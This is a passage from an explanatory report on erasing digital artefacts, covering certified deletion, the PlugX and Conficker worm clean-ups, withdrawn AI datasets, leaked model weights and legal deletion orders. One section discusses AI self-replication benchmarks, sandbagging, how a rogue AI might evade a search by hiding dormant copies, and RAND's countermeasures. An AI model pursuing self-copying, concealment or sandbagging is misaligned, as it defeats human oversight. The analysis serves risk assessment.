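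The scrambling has to prevent Bob from stealing even a few bits. In an earlier protocol, Coiteux-Roy and Wolf mixed the check bits with the bits of the message. With 100 check bits among 1,000 message bits, a cheat who reads everything is practically certain to be caught, but one who reads a single bit has less than a 5 per cent chance of being caught. Broadbent and Islam put Alice's random bits through a hash function before using them, so knowing a few of those bits gives Bob almost no information about the message.

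Alice must not release the key until she has Bob's results. If he had both the key and the qubits, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a perfect certificate of deletion. Broadbent and Islam suggest using the scheme for a loan. The borrower gives the lender an encrypted cheque for the repayment with interest, and arranges to send the key on the due date. If the lender wants his money back early, he must first prove that he has deleted the cheque. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf call their own method "more an alarm bell than a lock". The same is true of this scheme, because Alice can't force Bob to delete anything and can only find out whether he did.

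The basic idea works in the laboratory. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports an experiment that carried out Broadbent and Islam's protocol with photons. It stored the information in a twisting property of light that can take more than two values. The honest parties only need to prepare and measure single qubits, which is well within current technology. Storing the qubits is harder, because Bob has to keep fragile quantum states intact until Alice decides whether to ask for deletion. This experiment is a long way from a service that could keep a customer's files for years and then prove it had deleted them.

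Most of the recent progress has been theoretical. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) adds digital signatures to the quantum states so that anyone can check a certificate of deletion, not just the person who sent the data. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) considers a user who uploads her data through ordinary messages while the server prepares the quantum states. The server can keep those messages, which contain enough information to work out the states, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could still recover the data after the deletion. As with destroying a key, the guarantee depends on certain calculations remaining too difficult.

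Certified deletion can't help with a file that is already on the internet, because its owner can't encrypt other people's copies or turn them into qubits. Even a message sent in quantum form becomes an ordinary file once the recipient decrypts it. Certified deletion is for information that somebody has held but never read, but people usually want to erase a leaked file because others have read it.

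### What does an honest holder have to delete?

Even if Alice trusts Bob, he still needs to know what he has to do. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) assume that a company sincerely wants to delete a user's data, and try to work out how it can tell whether it has succeeded.

Their definition compares two versions of events. In the real version, the user gives the company some data and later asks it to delete them. In the ideal version, the user never contacts the company at all. The deletion is complete if nobody could tell the two apart afterwards by examining the company's memory and everything that the rest of the world has seen. More precisely, for any test *D* that gives an answer of 0 or 1,

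|Pr[*D*(real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is so small that it makes no practical difference.

This standard is hard to meet. A company that removes a file but leaves a gap of the same size on its disk would fail, because the gap shows that something was there. A company that keeps a record of the deletion request would fail for the same reason, as would the Galactic Library, where citations of the Earth documents survive.

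The company must also deal with derivatives, such as statistics or trained models that reveal something about the deleted data. Garg and colleagues note that this goes further than European data protection law, under which a company may apparently keep the results of processing that was lawful at the time. One way to comply is to use methods whose results hardly change when one person's data are left out, so that the company doesn't need to recalculate them after each request. (A later section discusses whether anyone can remove data from a trained AI model and check the result.)

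Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this definition combines deletion with privacy. It requires that no outsider can tell whether the data were ever there, so a company that let other people see the data can't comply, however carefully it deletes them later. Their alternative drops the privacy requirement and focuses on what the company itself keeps. A website that publishes its users' posts could presumably meet it. The alternative seems closer to what most people mean when they ask a company to delete something, and a company can comply with it.

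The stricter definition is closer to what a campaign against a dangerous artefact needs, because it includes data that other people have received. Under that definition, a company that publishes a dataset and then wipes all its own servers has not deleted the dataset if anyone else has downloaded it. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version for companies that share data, which requires reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests. A company could meet that standard by writing to everyone it knows has a copy, even if none of them deletes it.

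## What changes when the artefact can copy itself?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Worms are the closest real counterpart to the simulations that ran loose on Trantor, because they multiply without anyone deciding to copy them. Researchers watched what happened to machines infected with two worms, PlugX and Conficker, after the attackers had lost control.

### The PlugX clean-up

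PlugX lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely and steal its files. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop the version described here, which spreads through USB flash drives. Someone who opens an infected drive sees her files as usual, but the worm copies itself to her computer and then to any other flash drive she plugs in. It can therefore reach computers that their owners keep off the internet.

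Infected computers that are online contact a control server at a fixed internet address and wait for instructions. By September 2023, the attackers had abandoned one of these addresses. Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe in *Unplugging PlugX* how they took it over for $7 on behalf of the French security company Sekoia and put their own server there, a technique called sinkholing. They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record, but their server received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted it, 90,000 to 100,000 of them on any one day.

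The number of infected computers was probably much closer to the daily figure than to 2.5 million, because many internet providers regularly give customers new addresses. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, note that German providers typically do this every 24 hours, so one German computer could account for some 180 addresses in six months. But several computers in an office may share one address. Sekoia also held only one of four known control servers, and its researchers did not know what had happened to the other three.

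The attackers had left, but the infected computers would still accept commands from whoever held the address they contacted. SecurityWeek's *Self Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* quotes Sekoia's warning that a new owner could use them maliciously. The same weakness made a clean-up possible, because PlugX had a built-in delete command and its encryption was too weak to stop Sekoia from sending it.

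Aimé and Meslay worked out two methods for removing the worm. In the first, the server sends every computer the same single reply, which contains the delete command. Courthouse News explains that the worm then removes the files it created, stops running and deletes itself. Any infected flash drive stays infected. In the second, the server sends a small program that cleans the computer and any infected drive plugged into it at the time. This is more intrusive because the program rearranges folders on the drive and deletes data the worm collected there.

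Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to use either method, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection", according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. French police and prosecutors began their operation in July 2024, and Sekoia offered the tool to other countries through Europol, the EU's police agency (The Hacker News, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives the final figures. Thirty-four countries asked for records of infections on their networks, 22 expressed interest in disinfection, and ten took part. The server sent 59,475 disinfection payloads to 5,539 addresses, mostly using the simpler method. That is nearly 11 per address, perhaps because some addresses served many computers and some computers were reinfected from flash drives.

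In the United States, the FBI tested the delete command and then used it under nine successive warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Schneier, in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, quotes a report that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had exchanged messages with the server since September 2023. The FBI's total is less than a tenth of that, but the two figures can't be used to calculate a success rate because a computer's IP address can change.

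The operation could not reach computers that never went online or flash drives that stayed unplugged, and it left out infected machines in countries that did not take part. Even the second method cleans a drive only if somebody plugs it into an infected computer while the server is sending the program. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way PlugX spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

### Conficker after six years

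Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. About a third of computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB devices and through shared folders with weak passwords.

Every day, machines infected with the Conficker worm generated a new list of 250 web domains, the same on every machine, and tried to contact them. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these domains to send instructions, so defenders had to block all 250. Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed a group to do this, and the Conficker Working Group (2010) judged the effort very successful despite a few errors. Two of those errors, in March 2009, let the creators upgrade part of the network to a version that generated 50,000 domains a day and could also pass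 updates directly between infected machines.

Defenders kept Conficker's authors from controlling most of the infected machines, but cleaning those machines was much harder. Conficker accepted only instructions carrying its authors' cryptographic signature, so nobody else could order it to delete itself. It also switched off Windows updates and antivirus software, which might otherwise have removed it. In August 2010, The Register (2010) put the number of infected computers at six million.

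Asghari and colleagues followed the worm through sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the addresses that appeared each hour, to limit the effect of changing addresses, and compared the trends in 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after all the fixes were available. They then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended.

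If that rate had continued, a million infected machines would have taken about 30 years to fall to one. The actual time depends on when the old computers break and how long the last owners hold on to them, but a very slow decline is plausible. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that its victims replaced their computers later than other people did.

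Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster there (p = 0.54, far from significant). Some providers may have ignored the worm because its creators had abandoned it. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said some ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines.

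### Easier to find, harder to finish

Sekoia located tens of thousands of infected computers without searching any of them, because they contacted its server. But this method finds only machines that are switched on, online and trying to reach the right server. The FBI faced this limit with Emotet, another large network of infected computers. The Justice Department (2021) reported that by 19 February 2021, about 2,000 American computers had received a file meant to cut them off from the attackers, but thousands of others that had been active in the previous ten months had not.

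Worms are harder to eradicate than leaked files because one surviving copy can restart the spread without anyone deciding to share it. A forgotten copy of a leaked file stays where it is until its owner shares it, but an infected flash drive can spread a worm when its owner plugs it in to look at photos. A worm also doesn't depend on people's interest, so it can keep copying itself quickly for as long as it can reach vulnerable machines.

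Protecting those machines therefore limits the damage from copies that nobody has found, which deletion cannot do. Deleting PlugX from a computer did not protect it from the next infected drive, so the Justice Department urged owners to use antivirus software and install updates. Conficker provides some indirect evidence that updates matter. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peak infection rates about 5.5 times as high as countries with little, after adjusting for technological development and the use of vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software. Missed updates are therefore a plausible explanation for the difference, though the evidence is only a correlation.

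### Deleting files on other people's computers

The owners of the 4,258 American computers and networks were victims of a crime, and the FBI changed their machines without asking them. In its affidavits, the Justice Department cites a rule of criminal procedure that lets a judge authorise remote access when somebody has damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The department also quotes the rule's drafting history, which shows that one judge can approve a search of many victims' computers with a single warrant.

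Deleting malware from other people's computers is an unusual power for a government. A person whose house the police search normally finds out quickly and can challenge the search. The court that approved the PlugX operation let the government delay public disclosure from August until January, The Record reports, so owners could not have objected during it. The rule also refers to searching, seizing and copying data, and deletion goes further than copying. A faulty command could damage a computer that a clinic or factory depends on. A government that gets used to deleting malware might also later want to delete other things.

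The FBI replies mostly that the operation was narrow. It says it tested the command beforehand and found that the command did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of files. It arranged for internet providers to notify the owners, most of whom did not know their machines were infected. Doing nothing would also have harmed other people, since each infected computer could infect more flash drives, and a stranger could take control of the whole network for a few dollars.

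This reply is fairly convincing for the simple delete command. Hardly anyone wants PlugX, so it is reasonable to presume that owners would have agreed, although prompt notice and an independent check of the command would make the presumption safer. The case for the second method is weaker because it alters the owner's folders. Neither argument extends to a dataset or an AI model that somebody downloaded on purpose, because the owner may want to keep the file, and deleting it remotely would override her choice.

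### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI system that could copy itself would combine a worm's ability to spread with some ability to plan. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the separate skills that self-copying would need. Its 20 tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying computing time from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require.

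The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent.

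An average like this can hide poor results on individual tasks. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model onto new machines and keep it running there. A system spreading in the real world would have to do all of these things in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time, and one very difficult stage could bring that close to zero. Repeated attempts would improve its chances, but each failure might alert somebody.

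The institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real-world conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted. That judgement covers models released up to October 2025. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so it may not apply to current ones. The tests may also have understated what models could do at the time. The institute found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, although it searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model stating an intention to underperform unprompted.

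### Would AI copies be easier to eradicate?

A large AI model is much less portable than a worm. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is slow to send over a home connection. Running it entirely in fast memory would require at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Relatively few organisations own such equipment in quantity, and they can see who is using it. Renters need an account and a way to pay, and both leave records. Investigators could therefore start by checking a list of data centres instead of every computer in the world.

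Size is less of an obstacle inside the industry, though. A data centre might have a 10-gigabit connection, which could transfer the same terabyte in about 13 minutes. A model also needs all those chips only while it is running. A dormant copy of its weights could sit on a single cheap drive, using no computing time and producing no bills. Checking data centres might therefore stop every running copy and still leave dormant ones intact.

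The advantage from scarce hardware is also likely to shrink. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a system with a given level of ability has fallen quickly. In 2025, it put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. If a smaller model can later do what a dangerous large one does today, many more machines will be able to run it. An AI system might also use stolen accounts or hacked computers, so payment records would lead to a victim. Conficker's creators controlled millions of computers without renting any, although those ordinary PCs could not have run a very large model.

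Concealment could make the biggest difference. PlugX had a delete command that worked no matter who sent it. A capable AI system might notice the search and either ignore the command and move elsewhere, or stop running until the search ended. Two years without a detection would then be much weaker evidence of eradication than two years without a case were for smallpox, because the smallpox virus could not choose to wait out a search.

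It still seems reasonable to think that the largest models would be easier to eradicate, if the goal is to stop them from running and hardware owners cooperate quickly. The argument is much weaker for small models, and it is of little help in finding stored weights.

### RAND's options for a rogue AI

If an AI system had already spread worldwide, switching off one data centre would not be enough to stop it. Vox points out that widely used models already run in several data centres, and that stopping a rogue one might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Vermeer (2025) considered three extreme responses to a hypothetical AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked for measures that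 one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly.

A *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*, produced by a nuclear weapon exploding far above the ground, can damage electronics and power grids across a very large area. It would therefore also threaten hospitals, water supplies and food distribution. Servers that were shielded or outside the area would keep working, and unplugged drives inside it might well survive.

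A *global internet shutdown* would stop copies from moving between networks or receiving instructions. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no common off switch, so one country would struggle to shut it all down. Wherever the shutdown worked, it would disrupt payments and emergency communications. It would not delete any copies, so they could spread and receive instructions again once connections returned. Investigators would also lose traffic that might have led them to infected machines, as traffic did with PlugX.

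The remaining option is *tool AI*, a specialised system that people would build to fight the rogue one. It would do less physical damage than a nuclear explosion, but to reach every copy it would have to enter computers all over the world, mostly without their owners' consent. If it spread by copying itself, its makers might then have to eradicate it too. It would also have to be ready before the emergency and able to defeat a system that nobody had yet seen.

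According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), Vermeer concluded that none of the three options is a reliable solution, and that all involve great uncertainty, severe collateral damage and serious practical barriers. He told Vox that people discussing such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

A government would also have to decide what it was fighting before choosing any of these options. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape the international response. A mistake could do great harm if the response was a nuclear explosion over another country.

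## What has happened when AI datasets and models were withdrawn or ordered destroyed?

Researchers who publish an AI dataset usually want other people to copy it. Those people extract subsets, add labels and train models on it, mostly without telling the researchers. If the researchers later regret publishing it, they can delete their own files and close the download page. But unlike the French police with PlugX, they can't send a delete command to everyone else's computers.

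### MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC

Two datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, disappeared from their official websites in 2019 after critics objected to how the makers had gathered the images and what others were doing with them. Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help researchers train face-recognition systems. It contained about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Microsoft had collected them from the web without asking the people shown. DukeMTMC was a set of videos of people walking around the campus of Duke University in North Carolina, which researchers used to develop software that follows a person from one camera to the next.

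Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked for what was left. They listed every derivative of each dataset that they could find and collected the papers that cited the dataset or a derivative. They then read about a fifth of these papers to see which data each one had used. This is what they found after the withdrawals:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
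|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available from Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub projects still offering models trained on it | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives about 365 times. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team kept finding derivatives that were not on its list. It also could not count most uses outside published research.

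The original DukeMTMC videos came closer to disappearing than the Microsoft photographs, yet researchers used DukeMTMC data more often. Most of them did not need the videos, because someone had already cut out pictures of individual people to make a smaller dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, which tests whether software can recognise the same person in two images. This dataset was more popular than the original, and the takedown of the original did not affect it. An earlier count, in Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after the takedown, many of them at leading conferences.

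Models trained on the Microsoft photographs also spread the photographs' influence. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering such models, 18 of them under licences that permit commercial use. A company that trained a model on the photographs would clearly have broken Microsoft's terms. By downloading a finished model, it could get much the same result without holding any of the photographs, and it might not know that the model had been trained on them.

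These counts are now old, and later ones are patchy. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, and two using DukeMTMC. The drop from 21 is steep, but the two teams searched differently. Peng and colleagues looked for particular kinds of model that people commonly trained on the photographs. Chen and colleagues searched for the dataset's name, first on GitHub, where they found no system using it, and then through Google. Their search would miss any project that never mentions the name, so some of the drop may be due to a less sensitive search.

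DukeMTMC was still in use. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) compares methods on DukeMTMC and one other dataset because they are the two most widely used in the work it covers. The review notes that Duke has retracted DukeMTMC and that some researchers continue to use it. It gives the dataset's size as 36,411 images, which is the size of the cropped version, so the original's name now more or less refers to that derivative.

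### Tiny Images

Tiny Images was a collection of 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered by searching the web for a long list of nouns. The list included slurs, which became labels on photographs of people. Two researchers, Prabhu and Birhane, pointed this out in 2020, and MIT withdrew the dataset. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), hundreds of computer vision papers had used it.

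The Princeton team did not count later uses of Tiny Images. Chen and colleagues found two projects using it in 2022, but its best-known derivatives have different names. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images that students still use to learn image recognition. Ten of the code projects in Chen and colleagues' survey used CIFAR data.

CIFAR's survival is less worrying than that of the Microsoft photographs. Its makers chose ordinary categories such as frogs and lorries and had people check the labels, so the pictures came without the slurs. A derivative needs erasing only if it keeps the part that made the original harmful. A campaign to erase everything derived from Tiny Images would spend most of its effort on harmless pictures.

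### Why withdrawal had so little effect

A withdrawal can work even if copies survive, provided that the people who have them stop using them. To do so, they have to know about the withdrawal and understand the reason for it. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but the apology did not appear on any official page. The dataset's web address stopped working, which also happens to many datasets that nobody has withdrawn, as the earlier figures on link rot show.

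*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a study of six prominent retractions, three datasets disappeared without any stated reason. It gives a better example from Papers with Code, a site that listed AI datasets. The site's page for Tiny Images carried a warning that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". But Papers with Code closed in 2025, so researchers can no longer see the warning there.

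Dataset makers also rarely know whom to tell when they withdraw a dataset. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 makers for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* and found that they could not track who was using their data. Counting citations helps a little, but many papers cite a dataset only to discuss the idea behind it.

Retracted scientific papers can stay in AI training data when nobody tells developers about the retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers, or one in three, in peS2o, a large collection of research papers used to train language models. For 79 per cent of the retracted papers in a checked sample, nothing else in the collection showed that they had been retracted. The matching method failed its first accuracy check, with 25 of 30 matches correct, but in a new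 sample 145 of 150 were correct. Even if a few matches are wrong, a model trained on this collection would learn from thousands of retracted papers.

Some newer datasets avoid part of the problem by keeping a list of recipients. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a collection of real and faked video available only to verified academic researchers who sign an agreement. If somebody in the recordings withdraws consent, the makers will remove that person's recordings and every fake made from them, notify everyone on the list, and require them to delete the same material. The makers acknowledge that they cannot recall copies. Unlike Microsoft, they will know whom to contact, though the list will be incomplete if any recipient passes the data on.

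There is also an argument against complete erasure. The researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, quoted by Peng and colleagues, worry about datasets that vanish while systems trained on them are still making decisions about people. An investigator who wants to know why a face-recognition system fails on certain faces may need the photographs it was trained on. A secure archive open to a few vetted users could provide them, but then a copy would exist permanently and somebody would have to guard it.

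### LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.8 billion captioned pictures. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined hash matching with software that looks for similar pictures, and outside organisations checked the new candidates. He identified 1,008 such links that still worked.

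LAION took down the dataset and its known derivatives on the same day, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links (LAION, 2024). It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. An earlier warning would have let LAION stop downloads sooner, but would not have recalled the copies downloaded since 2022.

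The contents of those copies depend on whether their owners downloaded the linked images. LAION distributed links, so once a host deletes an abuse image, every copy of the list becomes useless for finding it. But training a model requires the images, so many labs downloaded them. Deleting an image from the web does not remove it from those labs' files. The Stanford report, as 404 Media quotes it, warned that holding LAION-5B in late 2023 with its images downloaded implied "the possession of thousands of illegal images".

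LAION disputes the size of the problem. It compared its records with about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and with others from Thiel, and found 2,236 suspect links. It calls this an upper limit because most of the links that Thiel had not confirmed as live were probably dead. But the limit applies only to images that these organisations already knew about.

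The capture-recapture method gives a rough estimate of how many links the two lists might have missed. The Canadian hashes matched 1,129 links and the Stanford ones 1,714, and LAION's total of 2,236 implies that a little over 600 links were on both lists. If the lists were independent, there would be about 3,100 suspect links, and some 900 would still be in the dataset. Thiel also used Canadian data, though, so the lists were not independent and the estimate may be too low. On the other hand, some of Thiel's matches may not have been abuse images. Even so, the calculation is a reason not to treat 2,236 as the maximum.

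In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, and said that owners of old copies could clean them by deleting every link missing from the new list. Somebody with the old list could use the same comparison to find the abuse images, so LAION also removed about 65 million other links, most of which its software had flagged as probably sexual or otherwise unsafe. Only about one removed link in 29,000 is on the suspect list, and many of those no longer work.

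Nobody has published a count of the remaining old copies. LAION evidently expected some to exist, because in the same announcement it urged laboratories that "still make use of old LAION-5B" to switch to the new version. Researchers have good reason to switch, since the cleaned dataset has nearly all the same material and carries much less legal risk. This should reduce copying of the old version more than a request to delete it would alone, but it won't deter anyone who wants the images that LAION removed.

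Models trained on the original dataset were harder to deal with. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One was an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for making explicit pictures. Runway ML removed it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in late August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report and days after a Berkeley researcher asked the company why the model was still public. Runway described the removal as routine retirement of old research models. By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years, and another user soon put up a copy on Hugging Face, labelled as a mirror.

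### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anybody who has them can run it. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent containing all four sizes of the model. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, with the stated aim of saving Meta bandwidth.

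Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights or helped people get them. GitHub removed a popular script for downloading them, but this did not affect the torrent. It was unclear whether Meta had a valid copyright claim, because a training program had produced the weights, and copyright generally protects what people create.

The largest version took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive, and the smallest about 13. Within days of the leak, a programmer released software that shrank the smallest to around 4 gigabytes so it could run on a laptop. The shrunken version is strictly a derivative, because nobody can recover the exact original numbers from it. A hash search for Meta's files would have missed many of the models people were running.

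Other researchers soon built on LLaMA, including the team behind Vicuna, a chatbot that followed a few weeks later. They tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. The differences were useless on their own, but anyone who had the leaked weights could add them to LLaMA's and get a working model. If Meta had managed to erase every copy of LLaMA, it would have disabled Vicuna as well.

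In July 2023, Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses. This made the leaked files much less attractive, and better free models have since replaced both versions. When Miqu-70B, the Mistral model mentioned earlier, leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader consider giving attribution. He did not demand the model's removal.

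### Models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share image-generation models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to depict real people. Many were small add-on files that each make a general image generator reproduce one person's face. People had used them to make sexual images of actresses and of women who were not famous.

Users who opposed the ban copied the files elsewhere. In July, journalists found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. These add-ons are often smaller than a short video, so one volunteer could save hundreds in an evening. Everyone could also tell from the ban which files were worth saving, just as archivists had learned what to copy from the threat to American government data earlier that year.

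Some of this was avoidable. If Civitai had shared hashes of the banned files before announcing the ban, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies as they arrived. Altered files would still have got through, but the models would have been harder for ordinary users to find. A woman is better off if her classmates can no longer find a model of her, even if a stranger still has a copy.

### Can a developer take back an open-weight release?

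An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that developers cannot recall such a model after release. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, and they can run it where nobody is monitoring them. If somebody later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer of a closed model can block the requests or switch the model off, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make people use it.

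According to the same report, open weights also have large benefits, especially for researchers and companies that could not afford to build their own model. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers can examine how the model works, and they can repeat one another's experiments more reliably because nobody can take it back, whereas a company can change or retire a model that only it controls.

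LAION makes a similar argument about data. Thiel could find the abuse links in LAION-5B because anyone could inspect it. Companies that keep their training data secret may have gathered the same images from the same web pages, and no outsider could check. This is a fair point, but it is a stronger argument for giving inspectors access than for giving everyone a copy.

Defenders of open models also say that critics measure the wrong risk. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers argued for assessing an open model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. If dozens of models and any fluent criminal can already write a convincing scam email, releasing one more model that can do so changes little. The researchers found that most studies of the dangers had not made this comparison, so the evidence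 was too weak to show how much risk open models add.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, and for most models it is probably small. But a developer has to estimate it before releasing an open model, and can't undo the release if the estimate turns out to be wrong. If companies release 20 powerful open models, and each assessment has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing something serious, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 18 per cent. A closed model's developer can make the same mistake, but has some chance to repair it as long as nobody has stolen the weights.

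So the argument depends on how bad the worst plausible mistake would be. Losing control of a model like LLaMA mattered much less than it seemed to at the time, because newer models soon made it obsolete. But a model that gave many people a real ability to cause mass deaths would stay dangerous even after better ones appeared. Anyone deciding whether to release it openly would have to weigh the benefits against harm that no later takedown could limit. Releasing it in stages, first to a small group and then more widely, would have comparatively small drawbacks.

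### The right to erasure in European law

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. An organisation must erase the data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs them, it collected them unlawfully, or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on. It normally has one month to respond to a request. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research, and these might cover certain AI datasets.

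Two rules extend the duty beyond the organisation's own copies. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also say who the recipients are. Under Article 17, an organisation that has made the data public must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

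Both are duties to pass on a message. A university that gave a dataset to 40 named researchers can write to all of them, and each may then have to delete the person's data too. If the university instead let anyone download the dataset anonymously, it has nobody to write to and could comply fully with the law by putting a notice on its website. A careless publisher therefore has less to do, unless a regulator decides that allowing anonymous downloads was itself unlawful.

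In 2025, European regulators jointly examined how organisations handle erasure requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, chose this subject because people often use the right to erasure and often complain about it. For the resulting report, EDPB (2026), 764 organisations answered a questionnaire from 32 authorities. Nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations and the other 23 only gathered facts, according to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*.

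According to the summary in TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026), many authorities were concerned that organisations had no internal procedure for erasure requests or only an incomplete one. Some organisations struggled to weigh a request against other people's rights. Others anonymised the data instead of deleting them, with varying success. If someone can still work out whom an "anonymised" record describes, the organisation has kept a derivative of the data it was supposed to erase.

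These findings describe how organisations handle data they control, which should be easier to erase than copies held by others. They also rely largely on the organisations' own answers, which leave out anything the organisations have forgotten, as the laboratories' reports of their smallpox stocks did.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also require a company to destroy what it made from the data. The FTC did this in 2021 with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and that it had used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. Everalbum agreed to delete the photographs, the facial measurements it had taken from them, and any models or algorithms it had built with them, and to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a sworn statement.

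The FTC has used the same remedy several times. In 2022, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any models made from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

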